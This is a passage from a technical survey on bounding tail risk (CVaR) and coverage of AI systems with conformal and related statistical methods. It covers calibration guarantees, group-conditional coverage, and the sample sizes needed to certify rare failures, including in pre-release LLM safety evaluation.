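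For CVaR, a second theorem covers systems in which a higher λ raises the loss in some cases and lowers it in others, as can happen when λ sets the size of a battery operator's trades. The user must pick a t between the highest possible loss at the safest setting and α. If a case's loss falls as λ moves away from that setting, the loss never exceeds t and the transformed loss stays constant, so the transformed loss can vary only in cases where the loss rises.

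Yeh and colleagues call their bound "certain (as opposed to high-probability)", but it holds only on average over calibration sets, so the label is easy to misread. If the true share of serious cases were 2.4%, the CVaR would be 0.12, yet nearly a quarter of samples of 1,000 would contain 20 or fewer serious cases and produce a figure of 0.110 or less. The L-statistic figure of 0.136 is higher because it is meant to hold for 95% of calibration sets.

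### Counting where future losses fall

Shi and colleagues' Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control bounds the risk in a batch of m future cases. The n calibration losses divide the loss scale into n + 1 gaps, and each future loss falls into one of them. The method bases its bound on the distribution of how many future losses fall into each gap.

If two calibration losses and two future losses are all different and drawn independently from one distribution, their 4! = 24 possible orders are equally likely. The calibration losses can occupy six different sets of positions in the sorted list. Each set corresponds to 2! × 2! = 4 of the 24 orders, so each has probability 1/6. Each set also gives different counts of future losses below, between and above the calibration losses, so the six possible lists of counts, from (2, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 2), are equally likely. In general, with n calibration losses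 and m future ones, every possible list of counts has probability n! m! / (n + m)!, whatever the loss distribution. The method breaks ties by comparing other features of the cases.

To get a bound, the method rounds each future loss up to the top of its gap. If the calibration losses are 0.2 and 0.6 and the ceiling is 1, the six lists of counts give batch means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Five of the six are at most 0.8, so 0.8 is the bound at a confidence of 5/6. To bound CVaR, the user computes the CVaR of each rounded batch instead of its mean. At realistic sizes there are too many lists to check them all, so the software draws a random sample of them.

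In the running example, the method gives a 95% bound of 0.18 on the CVaR of the next 500 cases. This is higher than the L-statistic figure partly because a batch of 500 can have a high CVaR by chance even when the system's long-run CVaR is low.

### Two gaps in the occupancy proof

The counts are uniformly distributed when both the calibration losses and the future losses are random. But the method draws uniform counts for the calibration set the user already has, and given that set, the counts are no longer uniform. If the only calibration loss were at the 10th percentile of the population, about 90% of future losses would fall above it, so a small count above it would be very unlikely. The proof of the bound goes from random calibration losses to a fixed calibration set without justifying the step.

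The step can fail in the same paper's variant, which bounds the expected risk of the batch by averaging the rounded risk over all lists of counts. Suppose the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, β is 0.5 and there is one calibration case. In a batch of 100, the expected CVaR is about 0.96, because nearly all of the worst half have a loss of 1. The averaged bound is 1 if the calibration loss is 1 and about 0.75 if it is 0, so its mean is 0.87, which is below the expected CVaR. With 200 calibration cases and a batch of 500, the shortfall is still about 0.02. Shi and colleagues did not see this problem on real data, where the variant kept the average CVaR between 0.379 and 0.387 for a target of 0.4.

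The example doesn't refute the high-confidence bound. When losses are either 0 or 1 and the batch is unlimited, the bound is equivalent to the Clopper-Pearson limit, which is valid. Proving the bound valid for other losses requires a further argument.

A separate problem arises when the user uses the calibration data to choose λ. Shi and colleagues state that the guarantee still holds, and for the proof they cite the 2021 argument about the first threshold at which the risk exceeds α. That argument works only if this threshold is the same for any data. This is true for the long-run CVaR, but the CVaR of a batch depends on the cases in it, so the threshold changes from batch to batch. A bound that is valid at each fixed λ could then fail more often at the selected λ. The 2021 argument would work for an infinite batch, whose risk is the population risk, provided that the bound is valid at each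 fixed λ.

### The comparison on 200 calibration cases

Besides the MS-COCO test described earlier, Shi and colleagues tested the occupancy method on gut-polyp images and Reddit comments. All three tests used 200 calibration cases and a required confidence of 90%, and each run measured the CVaR on a batch of 500 test cases. The table gives the share of runs in which the test batch's CVaR met the target, followed by the CVaR's average distance from the target.

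| Method | Gut polyps | MS-COCO | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-statistics | 84.4% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| Truncated Berk-Jones | 100%, 0.324 | 100%, 0.325 | 100%, 0.336 |
| Occupancy | 93.5%, 0.120 | 95.9%, 0.082 | 92.5%, 0.139 |

They conclude that the L-statistic method fails to control the risk, so they leave out its distances. But the test measured success on the 500-case batch, while the method is meant to bound the CVaR of the population. Even a bound that covered the population CVaR exactly 90% of the time would fall short of 90% on this test, because the batch has its own random error, with a variance 200/500 = 0.4 times that of the calibration estimate. The combined error has a standard deviation √1.4 = 1.18 times that of the calibration error, which is all the margin allows for. The margin therefore covers 1.28/1.18 = 1.08 standard deviations instead of 1.28. If the errors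 are roughly normal, the success rate drops to about 86%.

Most of the shortfall from 90% to 84% therefore comes from the test criterion. The remaining two points could be due to the small calibration set or to chance, since each of these success rates has a standard error of about one point. Another possible cause is the formula for σ that omits the losses, which Shi and colleagues repeat when describing the L-statistic method. If their code used it too, the 84% is weak evidence of how the method performs with the correct formula.

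The occupancy method met the 90% requirement on all three tasks, with thresholds chosen from the calibration data. It also met the requirement for the VaR interval from 0.85 to 0.95, where its lowest success rate was 90.4%, on MS-COCO. These results are good evidence that the two gaps in its proof did little harm on these tasks, but they do not extend to every loss distribution. Shi and colleagues attribute the success rates above 90% to the loss, which is the share of true items missed and takes only certain values. On 5,000 artificial cases with continuous losses, the success rate approached the required level as the calibration set grew.

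### Random weights on the ordered losses

Bayesian statistics leads to nearly the same calculation. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, treat the mean loss as an integral of the quantile function, which is known only at the calibration losses. They assume the function is as large as possible between these points, so their bound does not depend on a prior belief about its shape. The quantile levels of the calibration losses are also unknown. For n continuous losses, the gaps between these levels follow a uniform Dirichlet distribution, like the lengths of the n + 1 pieces of a stick broken at n uniform random points. The method draws sets of gaps many times, uses each set as weights on the ordered losses and the ceiling, and takes the 95th percentile of the weighted sums as the bound.

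Each weight is 1/(n + 1) on average, so the mean of the weighted sums is the figure that conformal risk control compares with α. The percentile adds protection against an unlucky calibration set. But Snell and Griffiths state their guarantee as a Bayesian probability given the observed losses, which does not establish that the bound holds for 95% of calibration sets. Proving that involves the same difficulty as the occupancy proof. Their theory also covers only the mean loss.

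For the mean, the finite-sample guarantee has now been proved. Gaffke proposed a test with the same random weights in 2005 and conjectured that it was valid. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, conjectured but did not prove that their interval had guaranteed coverage. In July 2026, Vlassis and Thomas proved Gaffke's conjecture for independent observations at every sample size in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) derives a confidence interval from the test and proves that the interval is asymptotically efficient, so with large samples it is hardly wider than necessary.

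This result extends to CVaR. When t is fixed in advance, as in the method of Yeh and colleagues, an upper bound on the mean of the transformed loss is also an upper bound on CVaR. The mean rises steadily as the filter becomes less cautious, so the 2021 argument applies to a threshold chosen from the calibration data.

Ties make the calculation easier. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) explains that the weights of equal values add up, so the example needs only three random shares: one for the 980 harmless cases, one for the 20 serious cases and one for the ceiling. These shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 980, 20 and 1. With t = 0, the weighted sums have a mean of 0.110, which is the earlier conformal figure, and a 95th percentile of about 0.153. If all 1,000 cases had been harmless, the bound would have been 0.03, compared with 0 from the L-statistic method.

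| Method | Figure for the 1,000 cases | What it is meant to bound | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, t = 0 | 0.110 | CVaR on average over calibration sets | Holds at the actual n |
| L-statistics | 0.136 | Population CVaR, 95% confidence | Only in the limit, without ties |
| Dirichlet weights, t = 0 | 0.153 | Population CVaR, 95% confidence | Holds at the actual n |
| Two binomial limits | 0.17 | Population CVaR, 95% confidence | Holds at the actual n |
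| Occupancy | 0.18 | CVaR of the next 500 cases, 95% confidence | Incomplete |

A company that wants 95% confidence in the population CVaR can therefore get a proven bound only 0.017 above the L-statistic figure. The company has to choose t beforehand, and its cases have to be independent. It also loses the binomial limits' simultaneous bounds on every measure and tail level.

*Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (Esfeh, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the random weights directly to CVaR, without fixing t. For each threshold, the software draws 5,000 sets of weights and computes the CVaR for each set. It accepts the threshold if at least 95% of the draws meet the target, after an allowance for simulation error. In the running example, this gives the same 0.153 before the allowance, because the share of harmful cases stays far below 10% in nearly every draw. In general, the result can be lower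 than with a fixed t, because each draw in effect uses the t that gives it the lowest CVaR. The 2026 proof doesn't cover letting t vary between draws.

The theorem in *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* does not fill the gap. According to the paper's supplement, the guarantees assume an "oracle" that supplies the true quantile levels of the calibration losses. The software instead draws levels at random, independently of the data, which Esfeh and colleagues describe as a numerical approximation. This substitution affects the proof, which requires that the weighted sum never be below the true CVaR. That holds with the true levels but sometimes fails with random ones. The theorem also concludes that the chosen threshold meets the target except for simulation error, with no allowance for an unlucky calibration set. No procedure that uses only 1,000 losses can achieve this, because a filter that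 occasionally lets through a catastrophe can produce the same 1,000 harmless cases as one that never does.

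## What exactly is promised, and about which cases?

The statement "the CVaR of this filter is at most 0.2" can refer to three different guarantees. All three assume that calibration and future cases come from the same source, but they differ in which calibration sets and which future cases they cover.

- A marginal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the user might have drawn and over new cases. Conformal risk control and the method of Yeh and colleagues give this kind.
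- A high-probability guarantee holds for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. For every other set, the long-run risk at the resulting threshold is at most α. The binomial limits and the Berk-Jones envelope give this kind, which *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) calls a calibration-conditional certificate.
- A batch guarantee covers a calibration set together with the next m cases. In at least a fraction 1 − δ of such pairs, the risk within the batch is at most α. The occupancy method aims at this kind.

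An operator who calibrates once has a single threshold and uses it for many cases. The three guarantees support different conclusions about that threshold.

### The spread behind a marginal guarantee

In split conformal prediction, the coverage from one calibration set can differ from the average over many sets. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the user sets the threshold at the 91st smallest calibration score. The true coverage is the share of all future cases that score at or below this threshold. As Angelopoulos and Bates explain, for independent cases with continuous scores this share follows a beta distribution, as the ordered values in the Berk-Jones method do. With parameters 91 and 10, the distribution has a mean of 90.1%, which satisfies the marginal guarantee, and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

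The same calculation for other sample sizes, always with a 90% target, gives these figures:

| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Sets with coverage below 85% | Coverage that 95% of sets reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% | 74% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% | 83% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% | 85% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% | 86% |
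| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | almost none | 88% |

With 1,000 cases, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, so Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that number as a rough guideline.

Suppose 500 hospitals buy the same diagnostic tool and each calibrates it once on 100 of its own patients. The manufacturer can rely on the marginal guarantee, because average coverage across the hospitals will be about 90%. But about 225 of the hospitals will have coverage below 90% for as long as they keep their threshold, and about 28 will have coverage below 85%. A hospital cannot tell from the guarantee whether it is one of them. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) therefore restricts the guarantee to "a not-yet-calibrated conformal predictor", or equivalently to the average over all possible calibrations.

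### Small calibration sets in medicine

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that the usual marginal guarantee is of little clinical use when data are scarce. It holds for a calibration set of any size, so an inexperienced user may conclude that the size does not matter. In their view, the argument for the guarantee assumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use, which they consider infeasible in a clinic.

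They tested this on images of colon tissue, each showing one of nine tissue types. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images, calibrated it many times on small sets, and measured the coverage from each calibration on separate images. With a 90% target and ten calibration images, coverage was below 85% in 19% of the calibrations, close to the 20% that the beta distribution predicts. They report that shortfalls of this size disappeared only with 200 calibration images.

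Kladny and colleagues also note the main reply to their critique, that bounds exist for a single calibration set. They cite a bound by Vovk, from which the last column of the table is calculated with δ = 0.05. They consider this bound informative only for very large calibration sets. Their critique excludes some related methods, including risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test, which give high-probability guarantees by design.

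The table supports their critique for ten cases, where the bound falls to 74%. For 200 cases the bound is 86%, and whether being four points below the 90% target matters depends on the application. "Very large" therefore seems too strong for 90% coverage, although rarer errors require more cases.

A user can also choose the coverage and confidence first, then look for a threshold that achieves both. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) uses the smallest calibration score that does so. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, 100 cases require the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, which raises average coverage to 95%. With 1,000 cases, the 916th score is enough, and average coverage is 91.5%. With fewer than 29 cases, even the largest score does not give the required confidence. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and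 colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee of this type for engineering models, where some regions of an aircraft's surface may have only a few simulated cases.

With a high-probability guarantee at δ = 0.05, an operator can treat the long-run risk of the installed threshold as at most α. This will be wrong for at most 5% of the operators who follow the procedure. Those operators cannot tell from the calibration data that they are affected, and recalculating with the same data will not help.

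### The next batch

The risk in next month's cases can differ from the long-run risk because each batch adds its own random error. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the number of covered cases in a batch follows a beta-binomial distribution, so coverage varies more from batch to batch than the beta distribution for long-run coverage would suggest. With 1,000 calibration cases, the standard deviation is 0.9 percentage points for long-run coverage and 3.1 points for coverage among the next 100 patients.

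Errors within a batch also tend to occur together. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) describes this dependence as a Pólya urn, in which each draw makes the same result more likely next time. Suppose the threshold is the largest of ten calibration scores. The first future case exceeds it with probability 1/11, or 9%. If it does, the threshold is probably too low, and the probability for the second case rises to 2/12, or 17%.

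A marginal guarantee limits only the expected share of errors in a batch, but a user can calculate how high the actual share may go. *Transductive Conformal Inference for Full Ranking* (2025) notes that the user can also control the actual share with a chosen probability by making the prediction sets more conservative.

An operator who calibrates once may apply a batch guarantee to one batch, such as the next month's cases. Every month uses the same threshold, so a 90% guarantee does not mean that nine months out of ten will meet the target. Shi and colleagues used 200 calibration cases and batches of 500. At those sizes, if errors are roughly normal, fewer than 1% of batches miss the target with a typical calibration set, but more than half miss it with a set from the unluckiest 5%.

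Fresh data can show which situation the operator is in. Zwart recommends fixing the threshold and then checking it on an audit set of labelled cases that were not used in calibration. If 50 of 500 audited cases are errors, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the system's true error rate is 12.5% at 95% confidence. This holds even if the original calibration set was unrepresentative by chance. The operator has to choose the threshold and the error rate to check before looking at the audit results.

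### What a marginal CVaR bound implies

For the mean loss, a marginal guarantee means that the true risk, averaged over calibration sets, is at most α. CVaR is not a plain average over cases, but the same conclusion follows from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula.

Suppose that a share w of losses comes from a distribution P₁ and the rest from P₂. For any fixed t, the average of t + (L − t)₊/(1 − β) over all the losses is the weighted average of its values for P₁ and P₂. Those two values are never below CVaR(P₁) and CVaR(P₂). This holds for every t, including the one that gives the minimum for the combined losses, so

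CVaR(wP₁ + (1 − w)P₂) ≥ w CVaR(P₁) + (1 − w) CVaR(P₂)

A measure with this property is concave under mixing. Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, proves concavity from quantiles instead and extends the result to weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail levels. He credits the shorter proof, which uses the formula, to Pertaia and Uryasev.

The loss in a marginal guarantee comes from a mixture of distributions, because chance first picks a calibration set, which fixes the threshold, and then a new case. Yeh and colleagues bound the CVaR of the whole mixture by α. Because CVaR is concave in the loss distribution, the CVaR of the installed system, averaged over calibration sets, is also at most α.

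A marginal bound on CVaR also bounds the average CVaR across calibration sets, because the CVaR of a mixture is at least the average CVaR of its components. VaR does not have this property, as Shapiro and Li (2026) show with losses of 0 and 1 in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*. For example, suppose that half of the calibration sets lead to a filter that never fails, and the other half to one that fails in 15% of cases with a loss of 1. Across the mixture, 7.5% of cases fail. At β = 0.9, the CVaR of the mixture is 0.75, which is above the average CVaR of 0.5. The VaR of the mixture is 0, but half of the filters have a VaR of 1, so the average VaR is 0.5 and can exceed a marginal bound on VaR.

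The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so the threshold a company installs can still have a CVaR above the target. Suppose each case has a loss of 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, and a company has 1,000 calibration cases and a CVaR target of 0.2 at β = 0.9. With t = 0, the method of Yeh and colleagues allows 19 calibration failures, since (190 + 10)/1001 is just under 0.2. If scores are continuous, the true failure rate at the chosen threshold varies across calibration sets, following a beta distribution with parameters 20 and 981. CVaR is ten times the failure rate here, so it has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.044. It exceeds 0.2 for about 47% of calibration sets and 0.25 for about 13%.

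Without such assumptions, the marginal guarantee only weakly limits the true CVaR of a single threshold. Since losses cannot be negative, at most half of calibration sets can give a threshold with a true CVaR of 2α or more, and at most a tenth can give one with a true CVaR of 10α or more.

### A small group can fail every time

Even if we knew the CVaR exactly, we would not know who suffers the harm. Suppose that 2% of patients are in a group for which a system always fails, with a loss of 1, and that nobody else suffers any loss. At β = 0.9, the worst tenth of cases consists of this 2% and another 8% without loss, so the CVaR is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. A hospital with a target of 0.2 would accept the system. More data would not change this decision, because the system does meet the target.

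CVaR does protect larger groups. CVaR at β = 0.9 is the average loss over the worst 10% of cases, and no group of that size or larger can have a higher average. If it is at most 0.2, so is the mean loss of any group with at least 10% of the patients. The limit rises to 0.4 for a group with 5% of the patients and to 1 for a group with 2%, which is no limit because 1 is the maximum loss. Raising β to 0.98 would raise the CVaR in the example to 1 and expose the problem, but bounding so small a tail takes more data.

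Failures can easily concentrate in this way when the same setting is used for every case. Cotton (2026) illustrates this in *Marginally Useful* with constant-width prediction intervals that have 90% coverage overall. Their coverage is close to 100% for inputs with little noise but well below 90% for inputs with a lot of noise.

### Why no method can guarantee each case

A patient would prefer a guarantee for people with exactly her age, history and symptoms. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Predicted ranges that are right for 95% of all patients might still be wrong for every patient under 25.

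Theorems by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, which Barber and colleagues restate, rule out a useful guarantee for each individual. If a method promises 95% coverage at essentially every combination of patient features, whatever the data distribution, its prediction intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every combination that has zero probability. Every combination has zero probability if some feature, such as an exact blood value, varies continuously. The calibration set then contains nobody with exactly the new patient's features, and without an assumption that similar patients have similar outcomes, the data cannot exclude an abrupt change in outcomes at that point.

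The theorem is about prediction intervals, but the same obstacle applies to a threshold on a risk score. A filter could meet a target for each individual case by withholding everything, which corresponds to an infinitely long interval.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however the group is defined. A simple method achieves this by lowering the overall error rate from α to αδ, because a group of share δ with an error rate above α would by itself push the overall rate above αδ. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this means overall coverage of 99.5% instead of 95%, which makes the intervals much wider. Their main theorem shows that no method meeting the requirement can essentially improve on this method's expected interval length.

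The simple method is equivalent to controlling CVaR. When every error has a loss of 1, an overall error rate of αδ is the same as a CVaR of α at β = 1 − δ. Controlling CVaR therefore protects every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of cases. For coverage, the theorem suggests that no method can give this protection with much smaller prediction sets.

### Groups chosen in advance

Conditional guarantees are easier to obtain if the user names the groups that matter. The simplest approach, which Angelopoulos and Bates describe for coverage, is to calibrate separately in each group. This also works for CVaR, since the user runs the same method on each group's smaller calibration set.

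Each group then needs enough cases of its own. In a calibration set of 1,000, a group with 2% of the patients has about 20 cases. With β = 0.9 and t = 0, the method of Yeh and colleagues gives a figure of 10/21, or 0.48, for this group even if all 20 cases are harmless. To reach a target of 0.2, the group needs at least 49 harmless cases, which takes a calibration set of about 2,450. For a high-probability guarantee at 95% confidence, it needs 149, which takes a set of about 7,450. If the guarantee has to hold for several groups at once with that confidence, the user must divide δ among them, which raises these numbers further.

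Separate calibration does not work directly for overlapping groups, because a patient may be over 70, female and diabetic at once. Barber and colleagues show that guarantees are possible for a restricted class of groups, such as all groups of patients who are similar by some fixed measure. How conservative the predictions must be depends on how complex the class is.

Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, works out this cost for a method that lets the threshold depend on a case's groups. The method fits the threshold to the calibration data by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen quantile of the score from the features of a case. With high probability over the calibration set, the error rate in every listed group exceeds α by at most an amount whose main term is of the order of

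√( α × d / (n × P(G)) )

Here d is the number of groups, P(G) is the share of cases in group G, and the formula omits a constant and logarithmic factors. For ten groups, 1,000 cases and α = 0.1, the formula gives 0.07 for a group with 20% of the cases and 0.22 for one with 2%, so the result is useless for the smaller group. Doubling the number of groups, or halving a group's share of the cases, about doubles the data needed for the same accuracy. Duchi shows that no threshold method of this type can improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors.

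An alternative by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès achieves exactly the target coverage in every listed group, but its guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over calibration sets, and it needs more computation. Users therefore have to choose between this exact average coverage and approximate coverage for the calibration set they have. Both methods control how often errors occur, not CVaR.

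### Guarantees for each action

In some applications, it is natural to group cases by the decision the system makes. A clinic may want to know how often things go wrong among the patients it sends home, since very safe decisions about other patients could hide those failures in the overall rate.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, start from a set of possible diagnoses that contains the true one with probability 95%. For each action, the user finds the worst outcome across the diagnoses in the set, then picks the action whose worst outcome is best. With probability 95%, the actual outcome is at least as good as that worst outcome. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for someone who knows only the prediction set and wants the best value they can guarantee with 95% probability. Like VaR, the guarantee concerns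 a quantile of the outcomes. It is marginal over patients, so the failures could all follow from the same action.

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to each action separately. The user cannot list in advance which patients will receive each action, because that depends on the prediction sets, and changing the sets moves patients from one action to another. The method therefore fits one threshold per action and chooses all the thresholds together.

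By their main theorem, the prediction set contains the true diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α among the cases that receive any given action. The probability is still an average over calibration sets. The price is possible excess caution, because coverage for an action may exceed the target by up to

(number of actions) / ((n + 1) × probability of the action)

With four actions and 1,000 calibration cases, coverage exceeds the target by at most about 1.5 percentage points for an action that 27% of patients receive. For an action that 2.7% receive, the bound is about 15 points. Above a 95% target, this would allow coverage over 100%, so the formula gives no useful upper limit.

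Zhu and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions, at a 95% target. Only their method reached the target for every action. It recommended quarantine for 2.7% of the test patients, while the other methods never did. Its prediction sets averaged 3.37 diagnoses, only slightly more than the earlier method's 3.25. But sets that average more than three of the four possible diagnoses give a doctor little information, so the experiment is better evidence for the guarantee than for the usefulness of the sets.

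A guarantee for each action does not protect a small patient group. Suppose a clinic sends 40% of its patients home, including a group that makes up 2% of all patients. If that decision is wrong for everyone in the group and right for everyone else sent home, the error rate among those sent home is only 5%. The guarantee also requires a finite list of actions, and Zhu and colleagues leave CVaR to future work.

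### Looking for groups that nobody listed

A user who does not know which groups may have low coverage can search for them. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) train a second model to predict from a case's features whether the prediction set will contain the true answer. If coverage is 90% for every kind of case, no model can do better than a constant prediction of 90%. A model that does better on held-out cases has found features associated with higher or lower coverage.

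The size of the improvement estimates how uneven coverage is, though the estimate is too low on average. The test needs no predefined groups, and in experiments it detected uneven coverage more reliably than the usual comparison of coverage across groups, which requires many cases in each group. It still needs labelled test cases, and a weak second model may miss poor coverage.

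## How rare a failure can the calibration data speak about?

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of the chatbot filter's cases and every loss is 0. The sample CVaR is then 0 at every tail level, but the filter may still fail in cases too rare to have appeared in the sample.

### The rule of three

When n independent cases contain no failure, the Clopper-Pearson limit on the failure rate p has a simple form. At confidence 1 − δ, it is the rate at which the chance of seeing no failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals δ:

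p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For δ = 0.05, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is 2.996. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. They credit the rule to Hanley and state it for n above 30. At n = 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact limit is 9.5%.

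For 1,000 harmless cases, the limit is 0.3%. At that rate, a system that handles a million cases a day would have 3,000 failures a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rate by query volume, and calls this a first-order approximation that assumes independent queries. The expected number of failures does not depend on independence, but the spread around it does. If many failures share one cause, some days may have none and others far more than 3,000.

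The limit is the highest failure rate that the sample leaves plausible, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that combining several limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose a company tests ten kinds of harm on 1,000 prompts each and sees no failures. Adding the ten limits of 0.3% gives a limit of 3% on the sum of the ten failure rates. But if that sum were 0.3%, there would be only a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so 0.3% is a valid limit on the sum.

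*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian approach, in which the user expresses existing knowledge as a probability distribution over the failure rate, called a prior. Priors meant to express no knowledge can give different estimates. After 1,000 harmless cases, a uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 0.1%, and the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.05%. An informative prior might use the failure record of an earlier version of the system. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how closely the two versions' failure rates match, which the 1,000 cases can hardly test.

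### Sample sizes for CVaR

With a maximum loss of 1, the worst possibility is that every unseen failure has a loss of 1. A share of up to 3/n of all cases then has this loss, and the tail contains a share 1 − β, so the upper bound on CVaR is 3/(n(1 − β)), or 1 if that is smaller. To certify a CVaR of at most α, the user therefore needs about

n = 3 / (α(1 − β))

cases, all of them harmless. At 95% confidence this gives:

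| Target level α | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.01 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

No choice of envelope can lower these numbers. If slightly fewer than 3 in n cases have a loss of 1 and the rest have none, a sample of n cases contains no losses more than 5% of the time. A bound that holds with 95% confidence for every loss distribution has to allow for this. A marginal guarantee needs about a third as many cases, because conformal risk control adds one worst-case loss to the sample, while the rule of three in effect adds three. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.999, that is 10,000 cases instead of 30,000.

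Any harm in the sample raises the number of cases required. If one case has a loss of 1, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the 30,000 cases become about 47,000. With two such cases, the 3 becomes 6.30, and the requirement rises to about 63,000. At two minutes per case, reviewing even 30,000 takes 1,000 hours. Even so, the target is not especially strict. If every failure has a loss of 1, a CVaR of 0.1 at β = 0.999 means one failure in 10,000 cases, or 100 a day in a system that handles a million cases daily.

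Evaluations of deployed systems are often much smaller. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether a company can deploy an AI agent, with an optional limit on CVaR. Its case study has 750 clinical audits and a reliability target of 76%. Even if all 750 audits had been harmless, the bound on CVaR would be 0.04 at β = 0.9 and 0.4 at β = 0.99. At β = 0.999 it would be 1, the same as with no data.

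### Why the scale needs a maximum

All these numbers depend on the assumption that no loss exceeds 1. Without a maximum, suppose that one case in a million has a loss of M and all others have a loss of 0. At β = 0.9, CVaR is M/100,000, which is 1 if M is 100,000 and 10,000 if M is a billion. Whatever M is, a sample of 1,000 cases contains only losses of 0 99.9% of the time. Any finite bound that a method reports for such a sample is too low for some M, so a valid bound would have to be infinite.

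Bahadur and Savage proved a general result of this kind for the mean in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (1956). The envelope that Snell and colleagues use permits an infinite maximum loss, but the leftover probability is then placed at infinity, so the bound on CVaR is also infinite. The online method of Chen and colleagues makes no assumption about where the cases come from, but it still requires losses to lie within a known range.

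Bounding VaR doesn't require a known maximum loss, because VaR doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it. The largest loss observed in 2,995 cases is an upper bound on VaR at β = 0.999, with 95% confidence.

The maximum loss is easy to name when the loss is a fraction, such as the share of a polyp's pixels that a system misses, but much harder when harms range from an insult to a death. If M is the maximum loss in the same units as α, the sample-size rule becomes n = 3M/(α(1 − β)). Suppose a company scores an insult as 1 and a death as 10,000, and accepts an average loss of 1 over the worst 10% of cases (α = 1, β = 0.9). It then needs 300,000 harmless cases. Dividing the whole scale by 10,000 doesn't change this number, because α and M shrink by the same factor.

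If the company instead capped the scale at 100, 3,000 harmless cases would be enough. But a death would then count as no worse than any other harm at the cap, and a filter could meet the target while causing a death in 0.1% of cases, or 1,000 deaths a day in a system with a million daily cases. It is more honest to cap the scale for everyday harms and report a separate limit on the rate of deaths, dividing δ between the two statements. After 3,000 harmless cases, the limit on deaths would be just over 0.1%, and the people deciding on deployment would see it.

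### The limits of testing

The same arithmetic limits the testing of aircraft systems. A common target for the most critical functions is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years on a single test system. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing cannot establish such rates. They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of several separately written programs, because this assumes the programs fail independently, and checking that at such low rates would also take too much testing.

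Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They observed that someone who starts with no particular belief about a system and sees it run for some period without failure should give it only about an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. A few thousand hours of testing without failure can make someone confident that the system will survive a billion hours only if they were nearly convinced before the test began.

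Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft because a developer can run many conversations at once. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. They then used automated graders to estimate how often the new model would misbehave after release. To check for new kinds of misbehaviour, they later audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They assumed they would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. The lowest rate they could expect to detect was one conversation in 35,000 (0.00286%). If a single appearance were enough, the lowest detectable rate would be about one in 230,000 by the rule of three.

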